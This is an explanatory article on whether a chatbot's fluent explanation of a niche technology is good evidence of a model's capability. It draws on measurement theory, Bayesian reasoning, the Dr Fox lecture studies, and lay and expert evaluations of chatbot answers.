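# What a chatbot's explanation of a niche technology shows about its capability

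## What is the test, and what is it supposed to show?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a computer program that produces text in reply to text. To judge how good a new model is, people can look up its published test scores, but many also run a small test of their own. They ask the chatbot to explain a technology that few people understand, and if the answer reads well, they conclude that the model is highly capable. For example, a programmer who has never heard anyone mention DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, gets a clear explanation of it within seconds and is impressed.

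The test appeals to people partly because the technology is obscure. People expect a chatbot to explain photosynthesis, because thousands of web pages do. A niche technology, which few people understand and few public documents describe, is supposed to be a fairer test because the model seems unlikely to have picked up a polished explanation of it.

Similar reasoning is easy to find in print. When ChatGPT was new, an essay in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, listed its feats before turning to its mistakes. The first feat was explaining quantum computing to a non-expert, followed by writing poems in the style of Keats and debugging JavaScript. Consumer journalists often run such tests. In Tom's Guide's *I just tested ChatGPT vs. Gemini with 7 prompts*, a journalist asked both chatbots to explain quantum computing to a ten-year-old with an analogy about pizza.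 ChatGPT used a pizza in its box to convey superposition, the quantum blend of several states at once. Gemini described a search for the best pizza combination, and the journalist preferred its explanation because it was simpler and more conversational. The journalist doesn't mention checking the physics, but after six more rounds credited Gemini with "technical expertise". Such comparisons are still being published. Caswell (2026), in *I tested GPT-6.2 vs. Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 5 tasks*, compared two of that November's newest models on everyday tasks.

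Researchers call this kind of test vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people, and 82% had tried models on their own prompts. They had reason to, since 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its published scores suggested. When asked how they judge an answer, 92% chose correctness and 59% chose clarity. The most common way of testing was to try tasks from their own work, where testers can usually spot a mistake. Few people know a niche technology well enough to do that. Other testers may still care about correctness, but they have little except clarity to judge by.

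### Where the answer comes from

Developers train a language model in stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word throughout an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, as the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, by Stephen Wolfram, describes the goal as a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far. *You Don't Know Jack About AI*, by Johnson-Yu and Shah, describes a later stage in which the model produces several responses to a prompt, people indicate which are better, and the cycle repeats until good responses are the norm. Developers now also train models extensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming exercises. Many chatbots can also search the web before they reply.

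The model's training data quite possibly included the few public documents that exist on the technology. Before the model's public release, human raters also steered it towards answers that people like to read, so a pleasing explanation is close to what it was trained to produce.

### Capability, benchmarks and construct validity

"Capability" here means what a model can reliably do across a range of tasks, as opposed to one impressive output. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as what social scientists call a "construct", a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly. Researchers have to use a proxy, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models.

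*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the right one. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Where it is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity.

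The informal test has the same parts, though the people who run it rarely spell them out. The phenomenon is capability in general, the task is a single explanation, and the metric is the listener's satisfaction. Measurement theory has two checks for whether such a metric is any good. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If the informal test is valid, the models that explain niche technologies best should also use them best, and the quality of their explanations should not simply reflect how smoothly they write about any topic.

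### Brainfuck, a language with eight commands

Brainfuck, a small programming language, makes it easier to see what an explanation does and does not cover. Urban Müller, a Swiss student, created it in 1993 to try to make the smallest possible compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a machine. A Brainfuck program works on a tape of memory cells, 30,000 in the usual version. Each cell holds a whole number from 0 to 255 and starts at 0, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer one cell right or left, while `+` and `-` raise or lower the current cell's number by one. The command `.` prints the character whose code is in the current cell, and `,` reads a character and stores its code there. The brackets `[` and `]` enclose a loop. At `[`, the program jumps past the matching `]` if the current cell is zero. At `]`, it jumps back to just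 after the matching `[` if the current cell is not zero.

That paragraph describes the whole language. Here is a complete program in it:

```
++++++[>++++++++<-]>.
```

The six plus signs set the first cell to 6. Because that cell is not zero, the program enters the loop. On each pass it moves to the second cell, adds 8, moves back and subtracts 1 from the first cell. After one pass the two cells hold 5 and 8, after two passes 4 and 16, and after six passes 0 and 48. The loop ends when the first cell reaches zero. The pointer then moves right, and the program prints the character with code 48.

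In ASCII, the standard numbering of characters, 48 is the code for the digit 0, so the program prints "0" rather than "48". Brainfuck is difficult partly because it has no command for multiplication, which is why the program has to add 8 six times, and no command for writing out a number. Sorting a list is much harder than printing a number, but even to print 48 as two digits, a programmer must first split it into 4 and 8, by building a division by ten out of loops, and then add 48 to each digit to get its character code.

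Example programs are also scarce. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports 2,028 projects tagged Brainfuck on GitHub, a large site where programmers publish code, against 684,596 for Python. Descriptions of the eight commands are easy to find because the language is a famous joke among programmers, but a ready-made program for a particular job is usually hard to find. Brainfuck therefore separates the ability to describe a technology from the ability to do something with it, a distinction the informal test does not make.

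### From a clear answer to a capable model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Brainfuck, reads an account like the one above, and decides that the model must be a formidable programmer. To get there they need all of the following:

1. The listener finds the explanation clear.
2. The explanation is correct.
3. It is more than a restatement of one of the model's sources.
4. It adds something to what a web search would have turned up.
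5. Whoever can explain the technology can use it.
6. The ability extends to other topics.

The listener observes only that the explanation is clear, and infers the rest. An explanation that got the loop rule backwards, saying that a loop repeats only when the cell is zero, would be just as clear. A correct explanation might paraphrase an encyclopedia article that the listener could have found without the model. A model might list all eight commands correctly and still fail to write a program that prints a two-digit number. A model that had mastered Brainfuck might also be bad at interpreting medical images.

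Doubt accumulates with each inference. If, for illustration, each of the five had a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. But a failed inference does not show that the model is incapable. A model may paraphrase an encyclopedia when asked for an explanation and still write excellent programs when asked for them, in which case the conclusion is true but the explanation was poor evidence for it. Whether the answer adds anything to a web search differs slightly from the rest, because it bears more on how useful the chatbot is to this listener than on what the model can do.

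### Who scores the answer, and against what

How much of the chain a test covers depends on its scoring. In a lay-comprehension test, a non-expert reads the explanation and judges whether it is clear and convincing, or whether they now understand. The pizza contest was a test of this kind, as was Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to explain something like I was 10 years old*, whose writer judged success by the feeling that "everything clicked". A journalist may also consider accuracy. In Tom's Guide's *I just tested the newest versions of ChatGPT vs Gemini vs DeepSeek*, DeepSeek won a round on explaining how training a language model resembles raising a child, partly for its "technical accuracy". But the journalist was still the judge, so the test could measure accuracy only as far as the journalist could recognise it.

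In an expert-graded test, specialists mark the chatbot's explanation for correctness and completeness. A writer in Physics World did this informally with ChatGPT's short answers on physics. He found no misinterpreted concepts and said the answers would have been "more than acceptable" from undergraduates. His assessment is much better evidence of correctness than a lay reader's approval, but it doesn't show whether the model could solve a physics problem.

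In a performance test, the model has to do something with the technology, and someone checks the result. Sharma and Chopra's benchmark does this for Brainfuck and four other obscure languages. The model receives the language's documentation and a problem in plain English, and writes a program. Software then runs the program on six test cases and compares the output with the right answer byte for byte, so nobody has to understand the program or find it clear. A program that fails any of the six cases earns nothing. The models tested solved very few of the problems in these languages, though the best of them solved all of the same problems in Python.

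A score also needs a baseline. Almost any answer is a gain over no answer, since a listener who had never heard of Brainfuck now knows that it has eight commands. Hackaday's *The Right Benchmark For GPT* (2023) objected to this comparison because a person without a chatbot still has a search engine. For most purposes, the fairer comparison is this web-search baseline, meaning what the same person could have found or done with a search engine and no chatbot. A human expert sets a higher bar, since an expert can explain the loop, write the program, and notice when the questioner has misunderstood. People who call an explanation impressive seldom say which comparison they have in mind, and an answer that is much better than nothing may add little to the first page of search results.

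### How far a pass should move anyone

Suppose the model passes. How much more confident should an observer now be that it is capable? Probability theory has a rule for this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an observer gives, before the test, that the model has the capability. The posterior odds are the odds the observer gives after the test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model has the capability, divided by its probability if the model lacks it.

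In this illustrative example, the observer starts with a 50% probability that the model is capable. Suppose 95% of capable models can produce an explanation that satisfies a lay reader, and 80% of incapable ones can too, because nearly all of them can write clear prose. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. A satisfying explanation therefore moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.19:1, which raises the probability only to about 54%. A harder test might be a set of Brainfuck programs that must run correctly. If 80% of capable models and only 2% of incapable ones pass it, the likelihood ratio is 40, and a pass raises the probability to about 98%.

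| Illustrative test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| Hard | 80% | 2% | 40 | 98% | 17% |

Capable models pass the hard test less often than the easy one, but a pass on it is much stronger evidence of capability because so few incapable models pass. As the last column shows, failing the easy test lowers the probability that a model is capable from 50% to 20%, even though passing it barely raises that probability. A chatbot that explains Brainfuck badly has therefore given its user a decent reason to doubt its capability.

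Repeating the easy test on one obscure technology after another does not help much either. On these numbers, it would take 22 passes to match a single pass on the hard test, even if each pass were independent evidence. The passes are not independent, because a model that writes agreeably about Brainfuck will probably write agreeably about DICOM for much the same reasons. The most important figure is the share of incapable models that would have pleased the listener anyway, here 80%, and someone who has tried one chatbot on one question cannot estimate it.

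## Can a non-expert tell a good explanation from a bad one?

A non-expert has to judge an explanation of DICOM by qualities such as how coherent it is and how confident it sounds. Researchers can measure how well this works by showing people explanations of known quality and seeing whether they rate the good ones higher. Psychologists ran such experiments on human speakers decades before chatbots existed.

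### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1970 an actor gave a group of American university teachers a lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Their hosts introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. Three researchers, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, had taken a popular article on game theory, filled it with invented terms, contradictions and false inferences, and coached him to deliver it with jokes and lively gestures. Two more groups later watched the lecture on film, according to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of the research that followed.

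The three audiences totalled 55 people, whom Armstrong (1980) describes as highly educated social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators. They found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense. Education Week (2014) reports that nine said they had read Dr Fox's publications. Naftulin and his colleagues, who published the study in 1973, concluded that students' satisfaction may be "little more than the illusion of having learned".

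That conclusion went beyond the evidence. The questionnaire had items on whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject and used enough examples, but none on whether the audience understood him. Someone could truthfully call Dr Fox interesting and still suspect that he had said nothing. In a forum discussion of *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a reader of the original paper pointed out that some written comments, such as "Too intellectual a presentation", look like face-saving ways of admitting confusion.

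Ware accepted much of this criticism a year later. In *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, Ware and Williams (1974) conceded that without any measure of learning, nobody could know whether an illusion had occurred. They hired the same actor to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, with padding replacing the missing ones, and he delivered each version once in a lively manner and once flatly. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it, and took a 26-question multiple-choice test.

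| Delivery | Teaching points covered | Mean rating | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, ratings did not differ significantly between the lectures with the most and least content, although students who saw the one with the most learned more. When the delivery was flat, students rated the lecture with 26 points well above the one with 14. Lively delivery also raised test scores, so it did more than hide missing content. A chatbot's fluent prose may likewise help people take in whatever it contains, but their enthusiasm is a poor guide to how much content there is.

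Later work mostly supports this. Strømsø describes a 1982 analysis of 12 variants of the experiment, in which Abrami, Leventhal and Perry found that a speaker's enthusiasm strongly affected ratings but had much less effect on learning, while the opposite was true of content. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Peer and Babad showed the original film to new groups of students and again got high ratings. This time they also asked the students whether they had learned anything, and most said no. Peer and Babad concluded that Dr Fox had not seduced his audience into believing they had learned. Strømsø is more cautious, because about 30% of the students did think they had learned something.

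Peer and Babad also talked to participants who knew some game theory. They found Dr Fox entertaining but recognised that the content was meaningless. Because the technology is niche, few people who ask a chatbot about it know enough to do the same. Somewhat reassuringly, most of the other students also noticed that they had learned nothing, but Dr Fox's lecture was incoherent. A coherent false explanation gives readers something definite to remember, which they may well count as learning.

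### Feeling that one understands

People can wrongly feel that they understand even familiar objects. In a 2002 study, Rozenblit and Keil taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

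These participants were judging what they already knew, so the study bears only indirectly on people who have just read an explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are particularly prone to the illusion when something is explained to them, because they assume that following it at one level means understanding it at a deeper one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it rather than how it uses radio waves. A person who learns that a DICOM file stores a scan together with the patient's details may feel that they know how DICOM works without knowing how a scanner and a hospital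 archive agree on a transfer.

Irrelevant technical detail can also make a poor explanation more satisfying. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding. Some of each kind also included irrelevant neuroscience. The first of three experiments tested 81 novices, according to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that the neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on the good ones. Students in an introductory neuroscience class showed the same pattern.

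*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a follow-up in which experts thought that the irrelevant neuroscience made good explanations worse. Non-experts gave higher ratings to explanations that included it, especially the bad ones. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews research that found people also prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or attach an empty label to the phenomenon. An account of a niche technology can easily have all three features. If a chatbot wrote that DICOM lets machines from different makers communicate "by means of its interoperability layer", a newcomer might not notice that the phrase only restates what needed explaining.

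### Lay ratings of chatbots' answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether laypeople can tell accurate chatbot answers from inaccurate ones. The researchers collected 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians graded the model's answers, and the researchers used those grades to class 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

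| Source of the answer | Rated valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Own understanding of the answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| Model, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

The doctors' replies are a poor yardstick for accuracy, although comparing the model with them makes the result sound dramatic. Some of their replies were rambling and full of typing errors, and six other physicians who judged both sets of answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Comparing the model's accurate answers with its inaccurate ones is more useful. Lay participants were only about 1.09 times as likely to call an accurate answer "valid" as an inaccurate one, a likelihood ratio that would raise someone's confidence in an answer from 50% to 52%. A verdict of "not valid" would lower it from 50% to 28%,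 but participants rarely gave one. In fairness to the participants, the "low accuracy" answers included some that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so some may have been doubtful or incomplete rather than plainly false.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied questions beyond medicine. Their 301 participants read models' explanations of answers to trivia questions or to exam questions in ten subjects, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers, which users do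 not normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Most of the information in the models about which answers were doubtful therefore did not reach the readers.

The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's, for example, had a median of 115 words in the long version and 34 in the short one. A third version left out the reasoning and gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it. People trusted the longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning.

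On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Overruling it did not improve their accuracy, since they were right in 33% of those cases and the model was right in 39%.

An older experiment directly compared people's approval of chatbots with the chatbots' ability. In 2023, developers were building cheap imitations of ChatGPT by training smaller models on its conversations, and some announced that they had nearly caught up. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained several such imitations and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare their answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions,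 the larger of the researchers' two LLaMA models scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to as much as 99% as the training data grew.

One of Gudibande and colleagues' examples closely resembles the informal test. Someone asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are ways of training a program by trial and reward, and the main difference is that actor-critic methods add a "critic", a component that estimates how good a situation is. The imitation model produced a tidy list that included the claim that REINFORCE has a separate critic for each action, when it has no such critic. The researchers judged the whole answer inaccurate, but a newcomer would see nothing wrong with it. They had removed coding prompts from the crowd comparison because they did not think crowd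 workers could review them reliably.

Ratings rose when the researchers started from a larger model, so popular approval was somewhat related to capability. But it was much less sensitive to knowledge than to style, which a model can learn easily.

### From medical answers to technology

Much of the best evidence on lay judgement comes from medicine, which differs from technology in two relevant ways. Most people have been ill and have some sense of what a symptom or side effect is, but very few have handled a DICOM file, so they have less background knowledge for judging an explanation of one. However, people can often try technology out, and a wrong command may fail at once, while bad medical advice can take weeks to show its effects. A lay-comprehension test ends when the listener has read the explanation, so the listener never tries the command. For someone who only reads, the medical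 results probably apply to technology too, since Steyvers and colleagues found similarly weak judgement in other subjects.

The age of the models is a bigger concern, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are far behind what people use in 2026. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models because these still produce false statements. This shows that there are still errors to catch, but not how well people would catch them. Newer models answer more questions correctly, so a reader who believes everything will be right more often without having become a better judge. That helps someone who only wants to learn about DICOM. But using the explanation to judge the model is circular, because the reader would have to know the model was reliable before they could trust their own approval of what it wrote. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, if developers fixed the obvious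 ones first.

### What a comprehension quiz measures

Most of the ratings so far record how people felt about an explanation. A lay-comprehension test can do better by checking whether they can answer questions about it. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this kind at Google. A Gemini model rewrote 31 difficult texts in simpler language, and 4,563 people were given the original, the simplified version or both. The researchers excluded anyone with a background in the subject. Each text came with two five-option multiple-choice questions.

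Among people who could look back at the text, those who read the original answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for those who read the simplified version. The improvement was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points, and was 3.8 points for news about aerospace, computer science and robotics. Despite these gains, readers of the simplified texts still got more than half of the questions wrong. This may be partly because they were paid survey-takers with an incentive to hurry, as Guidroz and colleagues acknowledge.

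Simplification also made people more confident in their answers, by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2. Confidence and scores did not always rise together. In biology and literature, readers became significantly more confident, but the researchers do not list either subject among those where scores clearly improved. In the technical subjects, scores rose, but the increase in confidence was not statistically significant. Guidroz and colleagues concluded that confidence is "not a good proxy for comprehension", which is a reason not to rely only on asking people whether they understand an explanation.

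A quiz can also miss an explanation's errors if its answer key is based on that explanation. Suppose a chatbot gets Brainfuck's loop rule backwards and says that a loop repeats when the current cell is zero, when it should be nonzero. If the quiz asks when a loop repeats according to the explanation, an attentive reader answers "when the cell is zero" and gets full marks, but now believes something false. Better writing makes this more likely because more readers understand the rule as stated.

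The Google quiz was slightly stricter than that. The researchers wrote the questions from the original texts, without seeing the simplified ones, so a rewrite that distorted the original could lower its readers' scores. Readers could still have scored well if the original itself was wrong. When someone asks a chatbot to explain a technology from scratch, there is no original to compare the explanation with. Examiners could write the questions from the official specification instead, but someone who knows the technology would have to supply the answers, and the result would no longer depend on the layperson's impression.

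### What a careful listener can do

In most of these experiments, people judged a single explanation. In real use, people can look for contradictions, ask follow-up questions and consult other sources.

A non-expert can sometimes find an error by looking for contradictions. Suppose the chatbot that reversed the loop rule also includes the program from the previous section and correctly states that it prints "0". A patient reader can trace the program using the rule as given. The first cell holds 6, so under the reversed rule the program skips the loop and never prints "0". Either the rule or the example must be wrong. This method works only when the explanation contains something concrete enough to trace and the error contradicts it. The false claim about REINFORCE didn't contradict anything else a newcomer could see.

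Follow-up questions help less than one might expect, because the listener has to judge the replies as well. Half an hour of discussion after Dr Fox's lecture did not expose him. With chatbots, the benefit seems to depend on the user. In *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), asking for help or expressing confusion was associated with larger gains in confidence among users who reflected actively during the conversation, and with smaller gains among those who did not. But confidence is only a feeling of understanding, and in the Google study that feeling was an unreliable sign of actual understanding.

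Checking sources is the strongest of these defences if people do it when they need to. Shekar and colleagues asked participants how inclined they were to look for more information after each answer. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 3.65 after the model's accurate answers and 3.88 after its inaccurate ones, and the differences between the types of answer were not statistically significant. Many people said they would check, but a bad answer did not clearly make them more likely to. A niche technology also has fewer sources to check against, and a listener who finds the specification is relying on that rather than on their own sense of a good explanation.

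Effort may also help, though the evidence is mixed. In 1982, Marsh and Ware reanalysed the later Dr Fox experiments and found that the speaker's enthusiasm swayed only students who had not been promised a reward for good test results. The others responded to the content. But Perry, Abrami and Leventhal found in 1979 that enthusiasm outweighed content only among students who were promised extra credit and had not studied the accompanying texts.

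Non-experts do better when a model accurately states how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure" and others with "I am sure", and people adjusted their trust accordingly. When the researchers counted only the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants became noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they still did not choose more correct answers. The improvement depended on that match, and someone who has read only one confident explanation of an unfamiliar technology can't tell whether its wording reflects the model's internal confidence.

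## What do experts find when they grade the explanations?

Someone who works with a technology can check a chatbot's explanation against what they know and notice what it leaves out. Researchers began collecting such judgements within two months of ChatGPT's release. In *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten experts, in fields from quantum information to ballroom dance, to write five common and five niche questions each. The neuroscientist's questions included how neurons communicate in the brain (common) and whether DREADDs, engineered receptors that let researchers switch neurons on and off, are a good method (niche). The experts then graded answers from two chatbots, ChatGPT and YouChat, on five-point scales.

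The answers averaged 4.5 for coherence and 4.2 for conciseness, but their accuracy was uneven. The experts put 111 of the 200 answers in the top two grades for accuracy and 38 in the bottom two, and seven of the ten experts gave at least one answer the lowest grade. When asked about one type of acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, ChatGPT listed the causes of another. YouChat confused the waltz with the Viennese waltz and described the wrong dance. Because nearly all the answers were coherent, Peskoff and Stewart thought non-experts would struggle to spot the wrong ones, as lay readers did in the experiments on medical answers.

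Niche questions scored only 0.16 points lower for accuracy than common ones. That is mildly encouraging for the informal test, but the study called a question niche if a specialist might ask it, even if many documents answer it. For example, it classed the question of why Rossini stopped composing operas at 37 as niche, although biographers have written plenty about it. The experts also applied different standards. The opera expert gave ChatGPT the lowest grade for denying that Maria Callas was American, and gave YouChat only one point more for saying that she was. Peskoff and Stewart therefore warn against reading much into the averages.

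In ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues took a similar approach on a larger scale. They had 484 experts in 32 fields write questions and then judge how factually accurate models' answers were and how well the cited sources supported them.

### An expert panel on superconductors

Cuprates are ceramics containing copper and oxygen, and many conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists discovered this in 1986 and still do not agree on why it happens. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots understand cuprate research as a specialist does. They assembled a panel of 12 experts, who recommended 15 review articles. The researchers took the papers these articles cite, added 28 recent ones, and selected 1,726 that report experiments. The panel also wrote 67 questions to test deep understanding of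 the field.

Six systems answered the questions. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini searched the web. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about user-supplied documents, used the 1,726 papers. So did a custom system, which could also retrieve figures. Nine of the experts graded the written answers without knowing which system produced them. They scored each answer 0 (bad), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (good) on four criteria: whether it presented competing views, covered the known facts, was brief, and relied on experimental evidence.

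NotebookLM scored significantly higher than all four web-searching systems on every criterion except brevity, where its lead was small. Guo and colleagues conclude that restricting a model to vetted papers improves its answers. This is plausible, since the web-searching systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed papers, but NotebookLM's instructions may also have raised its scores. The researchers had told it to write for a reader with a PhD in physics and to summarise the main competing points of view, which was one of the grading criteria. The custom system used the same papers with a simpler search method, and its coverage of the facts was not significantly better than that of any web-searching system.

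The panel found the systems surprisingly competent overall. They did best on questions with definite answers. For example, the experts asked about doping, which means altering a crystal's composition to change its number of charge carriers. All six systems gave satisfactory numbers for the doping level at which a particular electronic change occurs in one cuprate.

The systems did worse when a question required them to connect different kinds of experiment. One question asked for the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a point at absolute zero where a material changes from one phase to another as its composition varies. The panel listed ten lines of evidence for a full answer, such as a peak in the specific heat and a particular change in the number of charge carriers. Even the best answers covered only a small part of the list. Some of the missing evidence was in the 1,726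 papers, but the papers reporting it did not mention quantum critical points. The systems relied heavily on matching words, whereas a physicist would know that the measurements were relevant. A newcomer could not notice the gap, because an incomplete answer can still be accurate.

Other answers mixed sound conclusions with errors. Asked about the symmetry of the paired electrons that carry the current, NotebookLM correctly gave the dominant view. But it presented an early proposal about some cuprates as still possible, though later papers in its own collection had overturned it. It also cited neutron scattering as evidence, although that technique does not measure this symmetry and none of the references it gave mention the technique. The panel also found that the systems presented speculation as scientific consensus, usually in an authoritative tone.

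Guo and colleagues conclude that such systems may be a useful starting point for beginners but are unsuitable for serious scholarship without expert oversight. People running the informal test usually ask for a beginner's introduction, which these systems could often have written well despite all the weaknesses the panel found.

### Newer models

The systems gave these answers in December 2024, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is out of date. While they were writing it up, several panel members noticed that newer models handled text better. The researchers' overall impression, though, was that the models still could not retrieve the right graphs.

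In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5 mini, read the abstracts of about 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity and score how strongly each supported nine proposed mechanisms. The results matched much of what physicists already believed, such as which experiments support which mechanism. On a sample of 50 papers, the scores changed little when the researchers reworded the instructions, and somewhat more when they switched to another model. These results suggest that newer models can keep track of competing views across a large literature, which the 2024 systems did poorly. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and Cheng and colleagues did not ask experts to grade explanations.

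Experts have graded 2026 models on other kinds of work, with very different results. *EuroExec* (2026) gave six models decision tasks like those European executives face, and two specialists graded each answer without knowing its source. Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, while human experts, graded in the same way, solved 92.4%. In physics, by contrast, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that leading benchmarks are close to saturation, the point at which nearly every model passes and the test can no longer be used to compare them. This became clear only after experts rechecked the models' answers that had been marked wrong.

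The cuprate panel saw a similar contrast. Models do very well on questions with definite answers, and less well when they must decide what matters and weigh it. Explaining a technology requires both accurate facts and this kind of judgment. A model that can state Brainfuck's eight commands perfectly may still leave out what a newcomer most needs, such as the difference between printing a number and printing the character with that code.

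Specialised tools may also still have an advantage over general chatbots. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare answers to questions from their own specialties. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all five criteria, including accuracy. They did not know which system wrote each answer, but OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the survey. The study measured only preferences, so it does not show how many of the answers were correct.

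### Few graders, who often disagree

Expert grading is especially hard to arrange for a niche technology because few people are qualified to do it. Even in medicine, only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed for Feng and colleagues' study (1.2%) completed it. At that rate, researchers studying a technology with 200 specialists would get two or three graders. Personal requests, which Peskoff and Stewart used to recruit their experts, would probably get a better response, but a researcher's acquaintances may not be typical of their field.

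Grading also takes experts a long time. In *EuroExec*, answers averaged about 7,500 words, and grading all six models' answers to one question took around five hours. Guo and colleagues say that only a few people in the world could answer their questions at the level they were testing, and that such grading does not scale to other fields or even to newer models. Developers may have replaced the models by the time a panel finishes grading them.

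Experts who do take part often disagree. Feng and colleagues' physicians rated each pair of answers on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Two physicians who saw the same pair gave ratings within one point of each other 74% to 77% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if both chose ratings at random. Weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and was only 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Feng and colleagues describe the higher values as "moderate to high", which seems to overstate the agreement. The physicians may have disagreed partly because they worked quickly, since the median comparison took about two minutes.

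Experts sometimes disagree because their field is unsettled. Peskoff and Stewart's linguist called one answer invalid but added that other linguists would agree with it. DICOM experts can consult a published standard, so they would probably agree more often than cuprate physicists about whether a statement is true. They might still disagree about what a good introduction should include.

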